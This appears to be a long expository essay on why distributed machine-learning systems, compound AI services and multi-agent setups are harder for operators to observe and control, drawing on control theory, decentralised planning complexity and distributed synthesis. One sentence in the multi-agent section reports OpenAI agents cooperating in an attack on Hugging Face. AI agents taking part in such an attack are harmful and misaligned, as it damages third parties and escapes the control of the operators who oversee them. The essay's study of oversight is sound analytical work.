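# Why distributed machine-learning systems are harder to control than single programs

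## From one program on one machine to a distributed collection of software

Machine-learning programs improve at a task by fitting themselves to data, whereas ordinary software follows rules that a programmer wrote. For a long time, a machine-learning program ran on one computer. A large machine-learning service is now a collection of components: models, document stores, filters, and servers that carry out actions. Engineers can run and replace each component separately, and each can fail separately. The components sit on many machines and coordinate only by sending messages or using shared storage, which makes the collection a distributed system. The claim that such a collection is harder to control than a single program means that its operator, the person or organisation that runs it, has more trouble knowing what state it is in, predicting what a change will do, and making the change in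 time.

Michael Jordan and Tom Mitchell described the shift in "Machine learning: Trends, perspectives, and prospects", a July 2015 review in *Science*. They wrote that a classical system involved a single program on a single machine. By 2015 it was common to spread one system over thousands or tens of thousands of processors, and systems were becoming "complex collections of software" that offered analysts a range of services. They gave the example of a data-analysis stack from a Berkeley laboratory, with separate layers for storage, allocating machines, processing and access. Even this academic stack combined software from the laboratory, the community around the open-source engine Spark, and third parties.

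The review connects this to the broader idea of a learning system's environment, a term it uses in three senses. The first is the computing architecture, where communication between processors becomes a separate design problem. The second is the source of the data, which includes people who may have privacy or ownership concerns, analysts who set requirements (such as being able to plot the output), and the social, legal and political framework around them. The third is other learning systems and agents (programs that choose and take successive actions towards a goal), which may cooperate with the system or work against it.

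Jordan and Mitchell wanted algorithms with provable guarantees for a given environment, and they treated communication and privacy as quantities to trade against accuracy. For example, data may sit at several sites because they are too large to gather or because administrative boundaries keep them apart. This is the setting of federated learning, which trains a shared model without pooling the data. A theorist can then work out how much accuracy the learner loses as bandwidth falls. Jordan and Mitchell did not conclude that such systems are harder to control, but the same features of the environment raise that worry, because machines break down, data owners can object or withdraw, and other agents answer to somebody else.

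### Data and models outgrow the machine

In 2012, most deep-learning research still meant training a fairly small model on one computer. Researchers often used GPUs, graphics chips that do neural-network arithmetic quickly. *Large Scale Distributed Deep Networks*, a Google paper by Dean, Corrado and colleagues, reported that a GPU sped up training only a little when the model did not fit in the chip's memory, which was then typically under 6 gigabytes. A model stores what it has learned in adjustable numbers called parameters. At four bytes each, 1.5 billion parameters would fill 6 gigabytes, and the largest network in Google's tests had 1.7 billion. Researchers had been shrinking their data or models to fit, which was tolerable for speech but much less so for high-resolution images.

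The data were growing too. *Scaling Distributed Machine Learning with the Parameter Server* (Li, Andersen and colleagues, 2014) put realistic training sets at 1 terabyte to 1 petabyte, and the models they supported at $10^9$ to $10^{12}$ parameters. One year of advertising logs at a large internet company held trillions of training examples, and billions more arrived each day. The same group trained on 636 terabytes of real data for *Communication Efficient Distributed Machine Learning with the Parameter Server* (2014).

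Google's DistBelief framework split the work in two ways. One was model parallelism, dividing a single network among several machines, which send one another only the values that pass between their parts. DistBelief ran models split into as many as 144 parts, but the speedup depended heavily on the model. A speech network with 42 million parameters ran fastest on 8 machines, at 2.2 times its speed on one. With more machines, the added communication took more time than the extra processors saved.

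Data parallelism keeps many copies of the model, trains each on its own share of the data, and combines the results as it goes. The copies then need a common place for the parameters, and the machines that provide it are the parameter server. The online textbook Dive into Deep Learning traces the core idea to 2010 and the "push" and "pull" operations to 2012. In the version that Li and colleagues released as open source in 2014, one round of training goes like this:

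1. **Compute.** Each worker machine $r$ takes its own examples $(x_k, y_k)$ and its copy of the parameters $w$, and works out the gradient $g_r = \sum_k \partial \ell(x_k, y_k, w)$. Here $\ell$ measures the prediction error, and the gradient gives the direction in which a change to $w$ alters that error fastest.
2. **Push.** Each worker sends $g_r$ to the servers.
3. **Update.** The servers add up the gradients, $g = \sum_r g_r$, and set $w \leftarrow w - \eta\,(g + \partial\Omega(w))$, where $\eta$ is the step size and $\Omega$ a penalty on complicated models.
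4. **Pull.** Each worker fetches the new parameters it needs and starts again.

A worker needs only the parameters that its examples use. In one test by Li and colleagues, each worker needed 7.8% of the model on average when there were 100 workers, and 0.15% when there were 10,000. Each server also holds only a slice of the model, so no machine has all of it.

If every worker must finish a round before the next begins, training runs only as fast as the slowest machine, and one dead machine stops it. Google's Downpour method let each copy of the model fetch parameters and send gradients whenever it was ready, so training could continue after a machine failed. But as Dean and colleagues explained, a copy almost always computes its gradient from parameters that are slightly out of date, because other copies have changed them in the meantime. The servers that hold the parameters also run independently,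 so their slices may have received different numbers of updates, or the same updates in a different order. There was little theoretical support for using this method with neural networks, but it worked remarkably well in practice. Under Downpour, "the current model" is only an approximation, whereas a single program keeps its parameters in one memory, where each has one value at any instant.

More machines also mean more breakdowns. Li and colleagues collected three months of job logs from one cluster at a large internet company. Jobs of about 100 machine-hours failed 7.8% of the time, jobs of 1,000 machine-hours 13.7%, and jobs of 10,000 machine-hours 24.7%, though the last figure is based on only 77 jobs. Most failures happened because jobs lost their machines or had to give them up to other work. The failure rate rose with job size, but much more slowly than it would have if every machine-hour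 carried the same independent risk. In that case, jobs of 1,000 machine-hours would have failed about 56% of the time.

### The size of training clusters now

Industrial problems in 2014 took 100 to 1,000 machines, according to conference slides by Li (2014). Google later replaced DistBelief with TensorFlow, which kept the parameter server, according to *A Survey on Distributed Machine Learning* (2019). Meta's *Networking at the heart of AI* (2025) reports that the company's clusters grew from 4,000 GPUs to 24,000 and then to 129,000 in less than two years. The larger systems did not keep Downpour's tolerance for failed machines. Meta's *Maintaining large scale AI capacity* (2024) says that generative AI jobs are very sensitive to interruptions and often span thousands of host machines that have to work together.

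Newer AI chips can do several times the work of older ones, so the research organisation Epoch AI measures a site's computing capacity by how many Nvidia H100s, a widely used AI chip, would match its peak performance. The leading sites of mid-2024 had about 100,000 H100 equivalents, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* projected 1.4 million in 2026 for Colossus 2, a site of Elon Musk's company SpaceXAI. By Epoch AI's count, the record for a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists New Carlisle, which Amazon and Anthropic share, as the largest site by power capacity in November 2026, at about 1,037 megawatts; the city of San Diego draws about 800 on average. These figures are for whole sites, each of which can run many jobs at once, and a single training job may use a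 fraction of a site's capacity.

A single site can now span several buildings. Meta's *Building Prometheus* (2026) describes a cluster, Prometheus, that will occupy several data-centre buildings in one region, joined by a special network layer. According to Hardwareluxx's *Meta Prometheus*, the finished cluster should have about a million GPUs, and it mixes successive generations of Nvidia hardware that differ in memory, networking and power draw. Meta has already trained models on the first stage. Shilov (2026), in *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters*, reports that across the industry, one data centre can no longer power and cool the largest clusters, so network suppliers are working on links between regions.

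A model's operator doesn't have to own any of the hardware that runs it. For example, Epoch AI lists SpaceXAI as the owner of Colossus 1 and Anthropic as its user.

### From one model to a compound system

The systems described so far use many machines but still produce a single model. From about 2020, developers also began to split the service that users see into separate components. *From Standalone LLMs to Integrated Intelligence* (Chen, Ye and Wang, 2025), a survey of more than 220 papers, gives the reasons. A large language model on its own produces fluent falsehoods, has no information from after its training, and can take in only a limited amount of text at a time. Retraining is expensive, and attaching other components is often cheaper.

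The most common attachment is retrieval. An indexing program splits documents into short passages and turns each into a vector, a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings have similar vectors. When a question comes in, the program turns it into a vector too, finds the passages with the closest vectors, and gives them to the model along with the question. The answer then depends on the index as much as on the model, and someone can change the index in an afternoon without changing the model. Filters, calculators, payment systems and other models attach in much the same way.

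Researchers at Berkeley named the pattern a "compound AI system" in a 2024 blog post. Chen and colleagues write it as $f(L, C, D)$, where $L$ is the set of language models, $C$ the other components, and $D$ the design that connects them. The notation is loose, but $D$ belongs in it because the same models and components, connected differently, make a different system.

Splitting a system into separate components also makes it harder to tune as a whole. Engineers train a single neural network with backpropagation, which computes how much each parameter contributed to the error. This works because each layer is a smooth function of the one before, so its derivative can be calculated. A document search or a payment call has no such derivative. *Compound AI Systems Optimization* (2025) explains that compound systems consist of non-differentiable components and so need other tuning methods. Engineers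 can still improve each component, but they can't use backpropagation to adjust all of them together towards one measure.

### Agents that work with other agents

A language model acts as an agent when it chooses its own next step, calling a tool, reading the result, and continuing until the task is done. If one of the tools is another agent, the collection of software can grow while it is running. Common standards now make such connections routine. Chen and colleagues list several, including the Model Context Protocol, which links models to tools, and Agent-to-Agent, which carries messages between agents.

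People set much of the architecture and hierarchy in the multi-agent designs that OpenAI showed developers in 2025, whereas the company's newer agents form their own structures to suit the task, the newsletter Understanding AI reported in October 2026. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, said the company now sometimes trains its models alongside other agents, gives them tools for messaging one another, and encourages them to reach objectives together. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI agents took part in an attack on the company Hugging Face, a failure in which the agents cooperated too well. In September, OpenAI announced that 10,000 agents had worked together to solve a famous mathematical problem in a few days.

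It is less clear that anyone needs groups of that size. In Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 5.5, which Understanding AI also reports, the largest gain came from going from one agent to ten. A hundred agents did far better than ten or thirty within two hours, but the smaller groups caught up when they had more time. Brown said he had no evidence that the mathematical problem required 10,000 agents. He said 1,000 might have done nearly as well, but OpenAI had not run the comparison because of the cost. However, scientists at Microsoft Research and UC Berkeley reported in September 2026 that teams beat single agents on certain benchmarks even when the single agent had ample time, and that only the team ever finished one of the tasks. Still, the main benefit of a very large group at present seems to be speed, so an operator who cares more about oversight can often settle for ten agents.

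### One request through an assistant service

A software firm, the operator, might run an assistant for the employees of its client companies. An employee of one client writes that tomorrow's flight to Lisbon is cancelled, asks what their company will pay for, and says they want to arrive by noon.

1. The router, a small program that decides where each request goes, finds the first pool of model copies busy and picks a copy in the second pool. Both pools run the same model, one on Nvidia GPUs and the other on a different maker's chips.
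2. The model copy sends a search to the document index, which holds the travel policies of every client. The index returns four passages from this employer's policy.
3. The model copy drafts a plan and asks a tool server for the employee's calendar. A tool server is a program that carries out one type of action on request.
4. The model copy messages a booking agent. A travel company supplies this agent and runs it on its own machines, with a model that the operator has never inspected. The agent searches the airlines, possibly starting further agents to do so, puts a hold on a seat and sends back an offer.
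5. The model copy writes a reply and a payment instruction. A safety filter, itself a smaller learned model, checks both.
6. A second tool server charges the client's card, and the reply goes to the employee.

All three senses of "environment" appear in these few seconds. The request went to one of two pools, each running on a different maker's chips. It used the client's documents and a calendar covered by privacy law, and it depended on another company's agent. At least two firms kept records of the request, on about a dozen machines.

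A minute later the same question might take another path. The router could choose the other pool, the client could have uploaded a new travel policy, or the travel company could have updated its agent without telling anyone. The choice of pool can affect the answer even when both run identical models. Computers round off when they add long lists of numbers, and different chips add them in different orders, so the models can compute slightly different values and occasionally choose a different word. In a conference talk on training, Meta (2025) said that supply and cost can lead a company to mix hardware in this way, and listed numerics and reliability among the things to watch.

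### The single program as a yardstick

Here, "single program" means software that one operator runs on one machine, with one log and one off switch. The assistant would fit this description if its model ran on a workstation, with the travel policies in a folder on the same disk and no outside agent. The operator could freeze the program and copy its entire memory, or run yesterday's question again with everything else unchanged. The operator could also read a log in which each event has a definite place in the order, and stop everything by cutting the power.

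This is an idealisation. An ordinary desktop program already depends on an operating system and libraries that other people wrote, and no single workstation can handle a model with trillions of parameters. For models of that size, the single-machine case is useful only for identifying what the operator has given up.

A single program can also be hard to control in some respects. Jordan and Mitchell noted that developers often train a system on examples because this is far easier than anticipating the right response to every possible input. As a result, nobody wrote down the rule that the trained model follows. An operator with a full copy of the model's memory has a list of billions of numbers, which doesn't explain why the model gave one answer and not another. This difficulty is the same on one machine or ten thousand, so it is not evidence that distribution makes control harder. A fair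 test holds the model and the task fixed and compares running the parts together with running them on separate machines.

Suppose the assistant wrongly tells the employee that the company will pay for a hotel. If the model misread a clear policy, the program on the workstation would have made the same mistake. If the index supplied last year's policy because one of its machines had missed an update, the mistake came from spreading the system across several machines, and an operator who checked only the model would find nothing wrong.

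## What control means, and why divided information makes it harder

An operator who traces a wrong hotel promise to an outdated index still has to find out what else in the index is out of date and replace it before the next employee asks. Control theory, the branch of engineering concerned with steering systems, has a concept for each task. Both concepts refer to a system's state, all the facts about it at one moment that determine how it will respond next. A system is observable if an engineer can work out its state from its inputs and outputs over a period of time. It is controllable if inputs can move it from any state to any other in a finite time.

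### One gauge and one lever

Two numbers from the assistant are enough to show the difference. Let $q_t$ be the number of requests waiting in minute $t$, and $d_t$ the number of outdated passages in the index. Employees who get an outdated answer ask again, so suppose that every two outdated passages add one request per minute to the queue, and that the machines otherwise keep up with the traffic:

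$$q_{t+1} = q_t + \tfrac{1}{2}d_t, \qquad d_{t+1} = d_t.$$

The operator has a single gauge. If it shows the queue length, and the queue grows from 100 to 105, then $\tfrac{1}{2}d_t = 5$ and the index must hold ten outdated passages. The operator can work this out without inspecting the index, so the system is observable. If the gauge shows the number of outdated passages instead, it reads 10 every minute whether 100 people are waiting or 10,000, so the operator can't determine the queue length from it.

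The operator also has a single control input. Adding machines can clear requests from the queue but doesn't change the index, so the system isn't controllable with that input alone. Replacing passages changes $d_t$ directly and the queue a minute later, which is enough to control both $d_t$ and the queue.

| | Lever clears requests | Lever replaces passages |
|---|---|---|
| **Gauge shows the queue** | Observable, not controllable | Observable and controllable |
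| **Gauge shows outdated passages** | Neither | Controllable, not observable |

Engineers use matrices for larger systems. Suppose $x_{t+1} = Ax_t + Bu_t$ describes how $n$ variables respond to the inputs $u_t$, and $y_t = Cx_t$ gives the gauge readings. The system is controllable exactly when the matrix $[B, AB, \dots, A^{n-1}B]$ has rank $n$, meaning it has $n$ linearly independent columns. It is observable exactly when the matrix formed by stacking $C, CA, \dots, CA^{n-1}$ has rank $n$.

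These are weak requirements. Controllability puts no limit on the size of an input and requires only that the time be finite. To bring 100 waiting requests and ten outdated passages both to zero in two minutes, the equations require replacing 220 passages in the first minute, when only ten need it. Working out $d_t$ from the queue also depends on knowing the factor of one half, so if employees become more patient, the same calculation gives the wrong answer. An operator therefore needs a view of the state, a reliable way to predict the system's response, and a control that works in the time available.

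### Monitoring and good performance

In *Human-controllable AI*, Liu and Xu (2025) similarly define human control as the capacity to make informed choices, in adequate time, that influence what an AI system does. They also want someone to be responsible for the result. They concede that "meaningful human control", a phrase from debates about autonomous weapons, still has no universally accepted definition.

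Monitoring only gives the operator information. Liu and Xu use the example of a physician who disputes a diagnostic tool's conclusion. The physician has control only if the tool provides a way to change the diagnosis and the change takes effect. If the tool records the objection but keeps its original diagnosis, the physician is just monitoring it.

Control concerns what the operator could make a system do if conditions or wishes changed, so it also differs from how well the system performs under present conditions. An assistant might answer 99 questions in 100 correctly while its operator has no way to correct the other one. A mediocre chatbot on a workstation may be wrong far more often, yet its operator can go back to last week's version. When a service performs well, a long time can pass before anybody discovers that its controls don't work.

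### The argument in five premises

The case that distributed machine-learning systems are harder to control runs as follows.

1. To control a system, an operator has to know its state, predict what a change will do, and make the change in time.
2. No observer has the whole state of a distributed collection at one moment.
3. Tests of the parts do not fix the behaviour of the whole.
4. Some of the inputs and some of the parts belong to others.
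5. Interventions reach the parts at different times, or not at all.

If all five hold, everything that control requires is harder in a distributed collection. The operator has an incomplete picture of the state, predicts from tests that don't cover the combination, and makes corrections that arrive late or need somebody else's consent. The conclusion is only that control is harder, so an operator who manages such a collection well would not refute it.

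Some of the premises depend on distribution more than others. Five modules on one workstation can pass their tests separately and fail together, and a single program can learn from data whose owners later object. Problems of testing and ownership therefore support the conclusion only to the extent that distributing a system makes them worse. The missing overall view and the uneven arrival of interventions come from distribution itself, because separate machines can exchange information only through messages, which take time. The argument also lists disadvantages of dividing a system but no benefits, so it can't show by itself that an operator should prefer one large program.

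A theorist can test the premise about the missing view by changing who sees what and nothing else.

### Planning for one controller and for several

The usual model of a single decision-maker under uncertainty is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It has a finite set of states, a set of actions, a table $P(s' \mid s, a)$ giving the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, and a reward $R(s, a)$. At each of $T$ steps, the decision-maker sees the state and chooses an action, aiming to maximize the expected total reward. A policy specifies an action for every state at every step.

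In a partially observable MDP, or POMDP, the decision-maker no longer sees the state. After each action it receives an observation $o$ with probability $O(o \mid a, s')$, which depends on the action $a$ and the new state $s'$. Its policy has to map the whole history of observations to an action.

Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013), in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, extended this to $m$ agents. In their decentralised POMDP, or Dec-POMDP, the agents' combined actions determine the next state and a single shared reward, but agent $i$ receives only its own observation $o^i$. A local policy maps an agent's own observation history to its actions, and a joint policy consists of one local policy for each agent. An operator faces a problem of this form when they write the rules for every component in advance and then leave each one to act on what it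 observes. Because the agents share one reward, nothing that follows depends on conflicting aims.

For each model, theorists ask whether there is a policy whose expected total reward over $T$ steps is at least $K$. The answers below assume that $T$ is smaller than the number of states. The first two come from Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis in 1987, and the third from Bernstein and colleagues.

| Model | Complexity | Meaning |
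|---|---|---|
| MDP | P-complete | An algorithm can solve it in polynomial time, meaning that the time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. It is among the hardest problems for which this is true. |
| POMDP | PSPACE-complete | It is as hard as any problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. It probably has no polynomial-time algorithm, and exact methods take exponential time in the worst case. |
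| Dec-POMDP, two or more agents | NEXP-complete | It is as hard as any problem whose proposed solutions a computer can check in exponential time. It certainly has no polynomial-time algorithm, and exact methods most likely need doubly exponential time. |

For a problem of size 10, exponential growth gives $2^{10}$, or 1,024, while doubly exponential growth gives $2^{2^{10}}$, a number with 309 digits. The jump from one to the other comes with the second agent, and adding more agents does not move the problem into a higher complexity class.

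Bernstein and colleagues also considered agents whose combined observations would reveal the state exactly. With three or more such agents, the planning problem is still NEXP-complete. Their proof adds a third agent that sees everything but can neither affect the outcome nor tell the other two what it sees, so its presence makes planning no easier.

In all three models, "size" refers to the tables that list every state, and those tables grow quickly. Twenty components that can each be working or broken have $2^{20}$ combinations, over a million. A central controller with full information has to handle those combinations too.

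The proof for two agents uses a puzzle in which an $n \times n$ grid must be filled with square tiles, following rules about which tiles may sit side by side and which may sit one above the other. In the control problem, two positions on the grid are chosen at random. Each agent learns one of them, bit by bit, and then names a tile for it. The agents lose a point if they name different tiles for the same position, break a rule on neighbouring positions, or put the wrong tile in the top left corner. Neither agent knows the other's position, so they can be certain of never losing a point only if both follow the same correct tiling of the entire grid. For a grid 1,024 squares wide, the position-choosing phase takes 40 steps, but a plan that never loses a point must assign tiles to all 1,048,576 squares.

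A controller that saw both positions would only need to pick two tiles that suited that pair, without working out a tiling for the whole grid. The puzzle is hard for separate agents because each must choose a tile that works with every position the other might see.

### Counting the plans

A small example shows the same effect. Two agents act over three steps, each with two possible actions and two possible observations per step. An agent's policy specifies one action for the first step, one for each of the two observations that could follow, and one for each of the four possible pairs of observations after that. This makes $1 + 2 + 4 = 7$ choices between two actions, so each agent has $2^7 = 128$ possible policies. Two agents have $128^2 = 16{,}384$ possible pairs of policies.

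A central controller that receives both agents' observations and chooses both agents' actions has far more plans. At each step it can receive four combinations of observations and choose among four combinations of actions. It has $1 + 4 + 16 = 21$ choices to make, so it has $4^{21}$ (about 4.4 trillion) possible plans, including all 16,384 divided plans.

Yet the central controller's problem is easier. The controller can summarise everything it has seen and done in a belief, which lists the probability of each state. If two histories lead to the same belief, the same plan is best from then on. The planner can therefore start at the last step, find the best joint action for each belief that could arise there, and work backwards. Even if every combination of actions and observations led to a different belief, there would be $1 + 16 + 256 = 273$ beliefs. With four joint actions to compare at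 each, the planner needs at most 1,092 comparisons instead of having to search 4.4 trillion plans.

| Steps | Pairs of divided policies | Central policies | Beliefs the central planner must examine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16,384 | about $4.4 \times 10^{12}$ | 273 |
| 4 | about $1.1 \times 10^{9}$ | about $1.5 \times 10^{51}$ | 4,369 |
| 5 | about $4.6 \times 10^{18}$ | about $2.0 \times 10^{205}$ | 69,905 |

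At three steps a laptop could try all the pairs, so the example shows only how the two problems grow. By five steps, trying every pair is infeasible, while the central planner still has fewer than 70,000 beliefs to consider.

Divided controllers can't use this shortcut because they have received different observations and so have no common belief. The right action for one depends on what the other will do, which depends on observations the first never received.

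Suppose two routers each find a long queue half the time, independently of each other, and either can divert its overflow to a spare pool. The service gains 1 if exactly one router diverts, and loses 2 if both do, because the pool crashes. If router B never diverts, router A should divert whenever its queue is long, and the average gain is 0.5. If router B also diverts whenever its queue is long, the average falls to 0, and router A would do better never to divert. So A's best response to a long queue depends on B's rule, even though A sees the same long queue in both cases.

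A central controller that sees both queues would divert one of them whenever at least one was long, and would average 0.75. The separate routers can average at most 0.5, and only if the operator decides beforehand which of them may use the pool. The operator can do this by hand for two routers, but with longer histories, any change to one agent's plan can alter the best choice at many points in the other's, so the planner has to consider whole plans together.

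### Witsenhausen's counterexample

In 1968 the control theorist Hans Witsenhausen showed that dividing information between controllers can also change the form of the best rule. In a system with linear dynamics, quadratic costs and Gaussian (bell-shaped) noise, the best rule for a single controller that remembers all its observations is linear, meaning that it multiplies those observations by fixed numbers. Engineers rely heavily on this result, which makes the best rule easy to compute. In the same kind of system, the best rule need not be linear when two controllers share a goal but have different information.

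Lu and Li (2026), in *The Exact Boundary of Linear Optimality in Witsenhausen's Counterexample*, set out the problem like this. A starting value $X_0$ is random, with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$. The first controller sees it exactly and adds $U_1$, which gives $X_1 = X_0 + U_1$. The second controller sees only $Y = X_1 + N$, where $N$ is noise with standard deviation 1. It subtracts $U_2$, leaving $X_2 = X_1 - U_2$. Both want to minimise

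$$J = \mathbb{E}\left[k^2 U_1^2 + X_2^2\right].$$

The first controller has perfect information but is penalized for every move. The second can move without penalty, but its observations are noisy and it has no access to the first controller's observations.

Researchers usually compare methods at $k = 0.2$ and $\sigma = 5$. The costs below come from Zhu and Başar (2026), *A Multistage Extension of Witsenhausen's Counterexample with Linear Signaling*, and Kron, Gattami and colleagues (2012), *Iterative Source–Channel Coding Approach to Witsenhausen's Counterexample*.

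| What the controllers do | Cost |
|---|---|
| The first controller cancels the starting value itself | 1 |
| The first does nothing, and the second estimates as well as it can | 0.9615 |
| The best pair of linear rules | 0.96 |
| The first moves every value to +5 or −5 (Witsenhausen's own rule) | 0.4043 |
| The same idea with the best choice of two levels | about 0.3648 |
| Several slightly sloping steps, found by computer in 2012 | 0.1669 |
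| The second controller also knows the starting value | 0 |

With linear rules, the first controller's help is almost worthless. It lowers the cost by 0.16% compared with doing nothing.

Zhu and Başar work through a two-level rule that needs no computer. The first controller moves every positive starting value to +4 and every negative one to −4, at a cost below 0.3634. The second controller then only has to tell +4 from −4. Noise makes it confuse the two about three times in 100,000, and by a rough bound these mistakes add less than 0.0108, so the total cost is below 0.3742. The first controller's move changes the state and also conveys the state to the second controller, which control theorists call signalling.

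To find their rule, Kron and colleagues fixed the second controller's rule and computed the best rule for the first, then did the reverse, and repeated this until the cost stopped falling. To avoid getting stuck on a poor answer, they began with $k = 3$, where the first controller should hardly act, and lowered $k$ in stages to 0.2. They reached the lowest cost reported by 2012, but the method doesn't guarantee that it is the lowest possible.

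If the second controller has access to the starting value, the cost is 0. Without it, the best rule found by 2012 has a cost of 0.167, an increase due to dividing the information. An engineer who kept using linear rules, because they are best for a single controller, would have a cost of 0.96, nearly six times as much.

The penalty depends on $k$ and $\sigma$. Lu and Li claim to have found exactly when linear rules are best. When $\sigma$ is one half or less, a linear pair is best for every $k$. At $\sigma = 5$, their formula puts the boundary at about $k = 1.98$, so the standard example is far inside the nonlinear region. In that region, by their proof, the first controller's best rule lies outside a very broad family of well-behaved functions, which includes every function that can be defined piece by piece with polynomials. Their preprint is new, and other mathematicians will have to check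 it. If they're right, no simple formula for the best rule exists, although simple rules may come close to its cost.

A chain of three controllers adds a complication, because the middle one has to interpret one signal and send another with the same move. Zhu and Başar restricted the first two to linear rules, kept the same values for $k$ and the noise, and found three separate solutions. The first controller can do nearly all the work, the first two can share it, or both can leave it to the last. As the variance of the starting value rises, the best solution switches at about 21.9 from the first controller doing the work to the first two sharing it, and at about 28.2 to leaving it to the last. The two solutions perform equally well at each switch, so changing slightly late does little harm. But the best settings jump, so an operator who adjusts them gradually would pass through combinations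 that are worse than either solution.

### Writing programs that meet a specification

Dec-POMDPs and Witsenhausen's problem concern average performance, whereas Amir Pnueli and Roni Rosner studied guarantees in 1990, in a problem called distributed synthesis. In synthesis, a computer writes a program that is guaranteed to meet a specification. The specification is a set of logical rules about what must always or eventually happen, for example that every payment instruction eventually leads to a confirmation or a refusal. In distributed synthesis, the computer has to write several programs, each of which can read only certain inputs.

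Pnueli and Rosner proved that it is undecidable whether programs exist that meet a given specification, even for two programs that each receive an input the other can't see. This means no algorithm can answer the question correctly for every specification, however much computing power it has. By contrast, a Dec-POMDP with a fixed number of steps can be solved with enough computing power.

*Global Winning Conditions in Synthesis of Distributed Systems with Causal Memory* (2021) sketches the proof, which uses idealised computers called Turing machines. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can tell, for every such machine, whether it will eventually halt. The specification requires each of the two programs to print the memory contents of one particular Turing machine, step by step, until it halts. The environment can make one program run ahead of the other, and it compares their printouts.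 Neither program can detect how far apart they are, so both must simulate the machine correctly to be sure of passing the comparison. They can then meet the specification only if the machine halts. An algorithm for distributed synthesis could therefore tell whether any Turing machine halts, so no such algorithm can exist.

As with the tiles, the difficulty is that each program must be ready for anything the other might be doing. Bernd Finkbeiner and Sven Schewe later found exactly which arrangements cause it. *Distributed Synthesis for Parameterized Temporal Logics* (2017) describes their criterion, the information fork, in which two programs each receive information from outside that the other can't see. An algorithm can always decide whether suitable programs exist if there is no fork, but if there is one, no algorithm can decide this for every specification.

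The assistant has an information fork because the travel company's booking agent reads airline replies that the operator's model never sees, and the operator's model reads an employee's calendar that the booking agent never sees. *Symmetric Synthesis* (2017) shows that the problem can be undecidable even without a fork if the programs have to be identical. This is relevant to a pool of model copies, where the operator wants one program to behave well in every position.

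An undecidable problem can still have many solvable cases. Bounded synthesis searches for programs up to a fixed size, and any it finds are guaranteed to meet the specification. If it finds none, larger ones may still exist. The theorem's implications for machine learning are also limited for a more basic reason. Nobody has a complete logical specification of a good answer about travel expenses, so an assistant's operator could not ask for this kind of guarantee even on one machine.

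### How much of this applies to real systems

All these results concern the hardest cases, and most concern the best possible plan. The assistant's operator can accept a plan that is merely good if it avoids wrong payments and allows quick correction. In theory, though, approximating the best decentralised plan remains in the same class of difficulty as finding it, according to a 2003 result by Rabinovich and colleagues cited in *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (Goldman and Zilberstein, 2011). In practice, methods that improve one controller at a time often find useful plans. At the standard setting of Witsenhausen's problem, such a method reduced the quantity to be minimised by more than 80% compared with linear rules.

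The structure of the system matters more. If every component could send all its observations to the others instantly and without overhead, they would share one belief and the Dec-POMDP would become an ordinary POMDP. If the two routers exchanged a single yes or no, they would gain 0.75 instead of 0.5.

But Goldman and Zilberstein note that messages use bandwidth, can reveal information to competitors, and require agents to compute what to send. In every class of problem they studied, allowing agents to communicate left the worst-case complexity unchanged, because the agents still have to plan when a message is worth sending. They also found that agents don't need an elaborate code for their messages, because exchanging plain observations is enough to reach the best result.

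Control is also easier when the parts are independent. Goldman and Zilberstein give the example of two rovers on Mars. If neither rover's actions affect where the other ends up or what it sees, and the total reward is the sum of their separate rewards, the problem splits into two ordinary MDPs that a planner can solve one at a time. The problem doesn't split this way if both rovers push the same rock, or if one rover's flashlight changes what the other can see. They identified classes of problem between full independence and the general case, with complexity ranging from P to NEXP. An operator can sometimes choose where a system falls in this range. For instance, if each client company has its own document index, one client's upload can't change another's answers. But the clients still share pools of model copies, so one client's rush of requests makes the others wait.

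A third solution is to order the components so that each knows everything the previous one knew. Ho and Chu showed in 1972 that linear rules are again optimal in a linear-quadratic-Gaussian team if any controller whose information depends on an earlier controller's action also knows what that controller knew. In Witsenhausen's problem, this lowers the minimum of the objective function to 0. A similar ordering makes distributed synthesis decidable, and *Hierarchical Information and the Synthesis of Distributed Strategies* (2015) extends this to systems where the order changes over time.

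Components can also share all they know whenever they synchronise, a case examined in *Asynchronous Games over Tree Architectures* (2012). Synthesis then becomes decidable for some tree-shaped systems, such as a server with its clients, for which it is undecidable in Pnueli and Rosner's setting. But *Distributed synthesis for acyclic architectures* (2014) finds that synthesis takes exponential time for one server whose clients don't communicate with each other, and that each further level of the tree adds another exponential.

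The theorems therefore give good support to the modest claim that dividing information among components makes the general planning problem much harder, even if the components all share one goal and none of them fails. How much harder a particular service becomes to control depends on how far its operator can pool information, separate the parts, or put them in order. The assistant's operator can make its own two pools report to one place every few seconds, although their state will have changed slightly by the time a report arrives. But it can't make the travel company's agent report anything that the contract doesn't require.

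## Knowing the state of a system that runs on many machines

Each of the assistant's pools can report its queue length every few seconds, but adding two reports may give a total that was never correct. If the first pool counts a request and then hands it to the second, which counts it too, the operator sees two requests instead of one. On the workstation, the operator could freeze the program and count the requests. Freezing many machines at the same instant would require them all to agree on the time.

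### Events without a shared clock

In *Time, Clocks, and the Ordering of Events in a Distributed System*, Lamport (1978) defined the order of events without using clocks. Event $a$ happened before event $b$ if both belong to the same process and $a$ came first, if $a$ is the sending of a message and $b$ its receipt, or if a chain of such steps leads from $a$ to $b$. If neither event happened before the other, they are concurrent, and neither can have influenced the other.

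A client might upload a new travel policy to one index machine while a copy of the model reads the old policy from another. If no chain of messages connects the upload and the read, nothing inside the system shows which came first. The operator may therefore be unable to tell whether the policy was already out of date when the model read it.

Machines can still number their events consistently. In Lamport's scheme, each machine keeps a counter that rises between events, and stamps every message with the counter's current value. A machine that receives a message moves its own counter past the stamp. If the upload is number 12 on the first index machine, and the second machine has reached 7 when the copy arrives, the second machine records the arrival as 13. Within the system, a cause therefore always has a lower number than its effect. But a lower number doesn't prove that an event came first.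 A reading numbered 6 on the second machine, made before the copy arrived, may be concurrent with the upload. Sorting all events by number and breaking ties by a fixed ranking of machines gives every machine the same order, though parts of it are arbitrary. The order can also be wrong when people communicate outside the system. In Lamport's example, a person makes a request on one computer and then phones a friend in another city, who makes a second request there. The second request can get the lower number.

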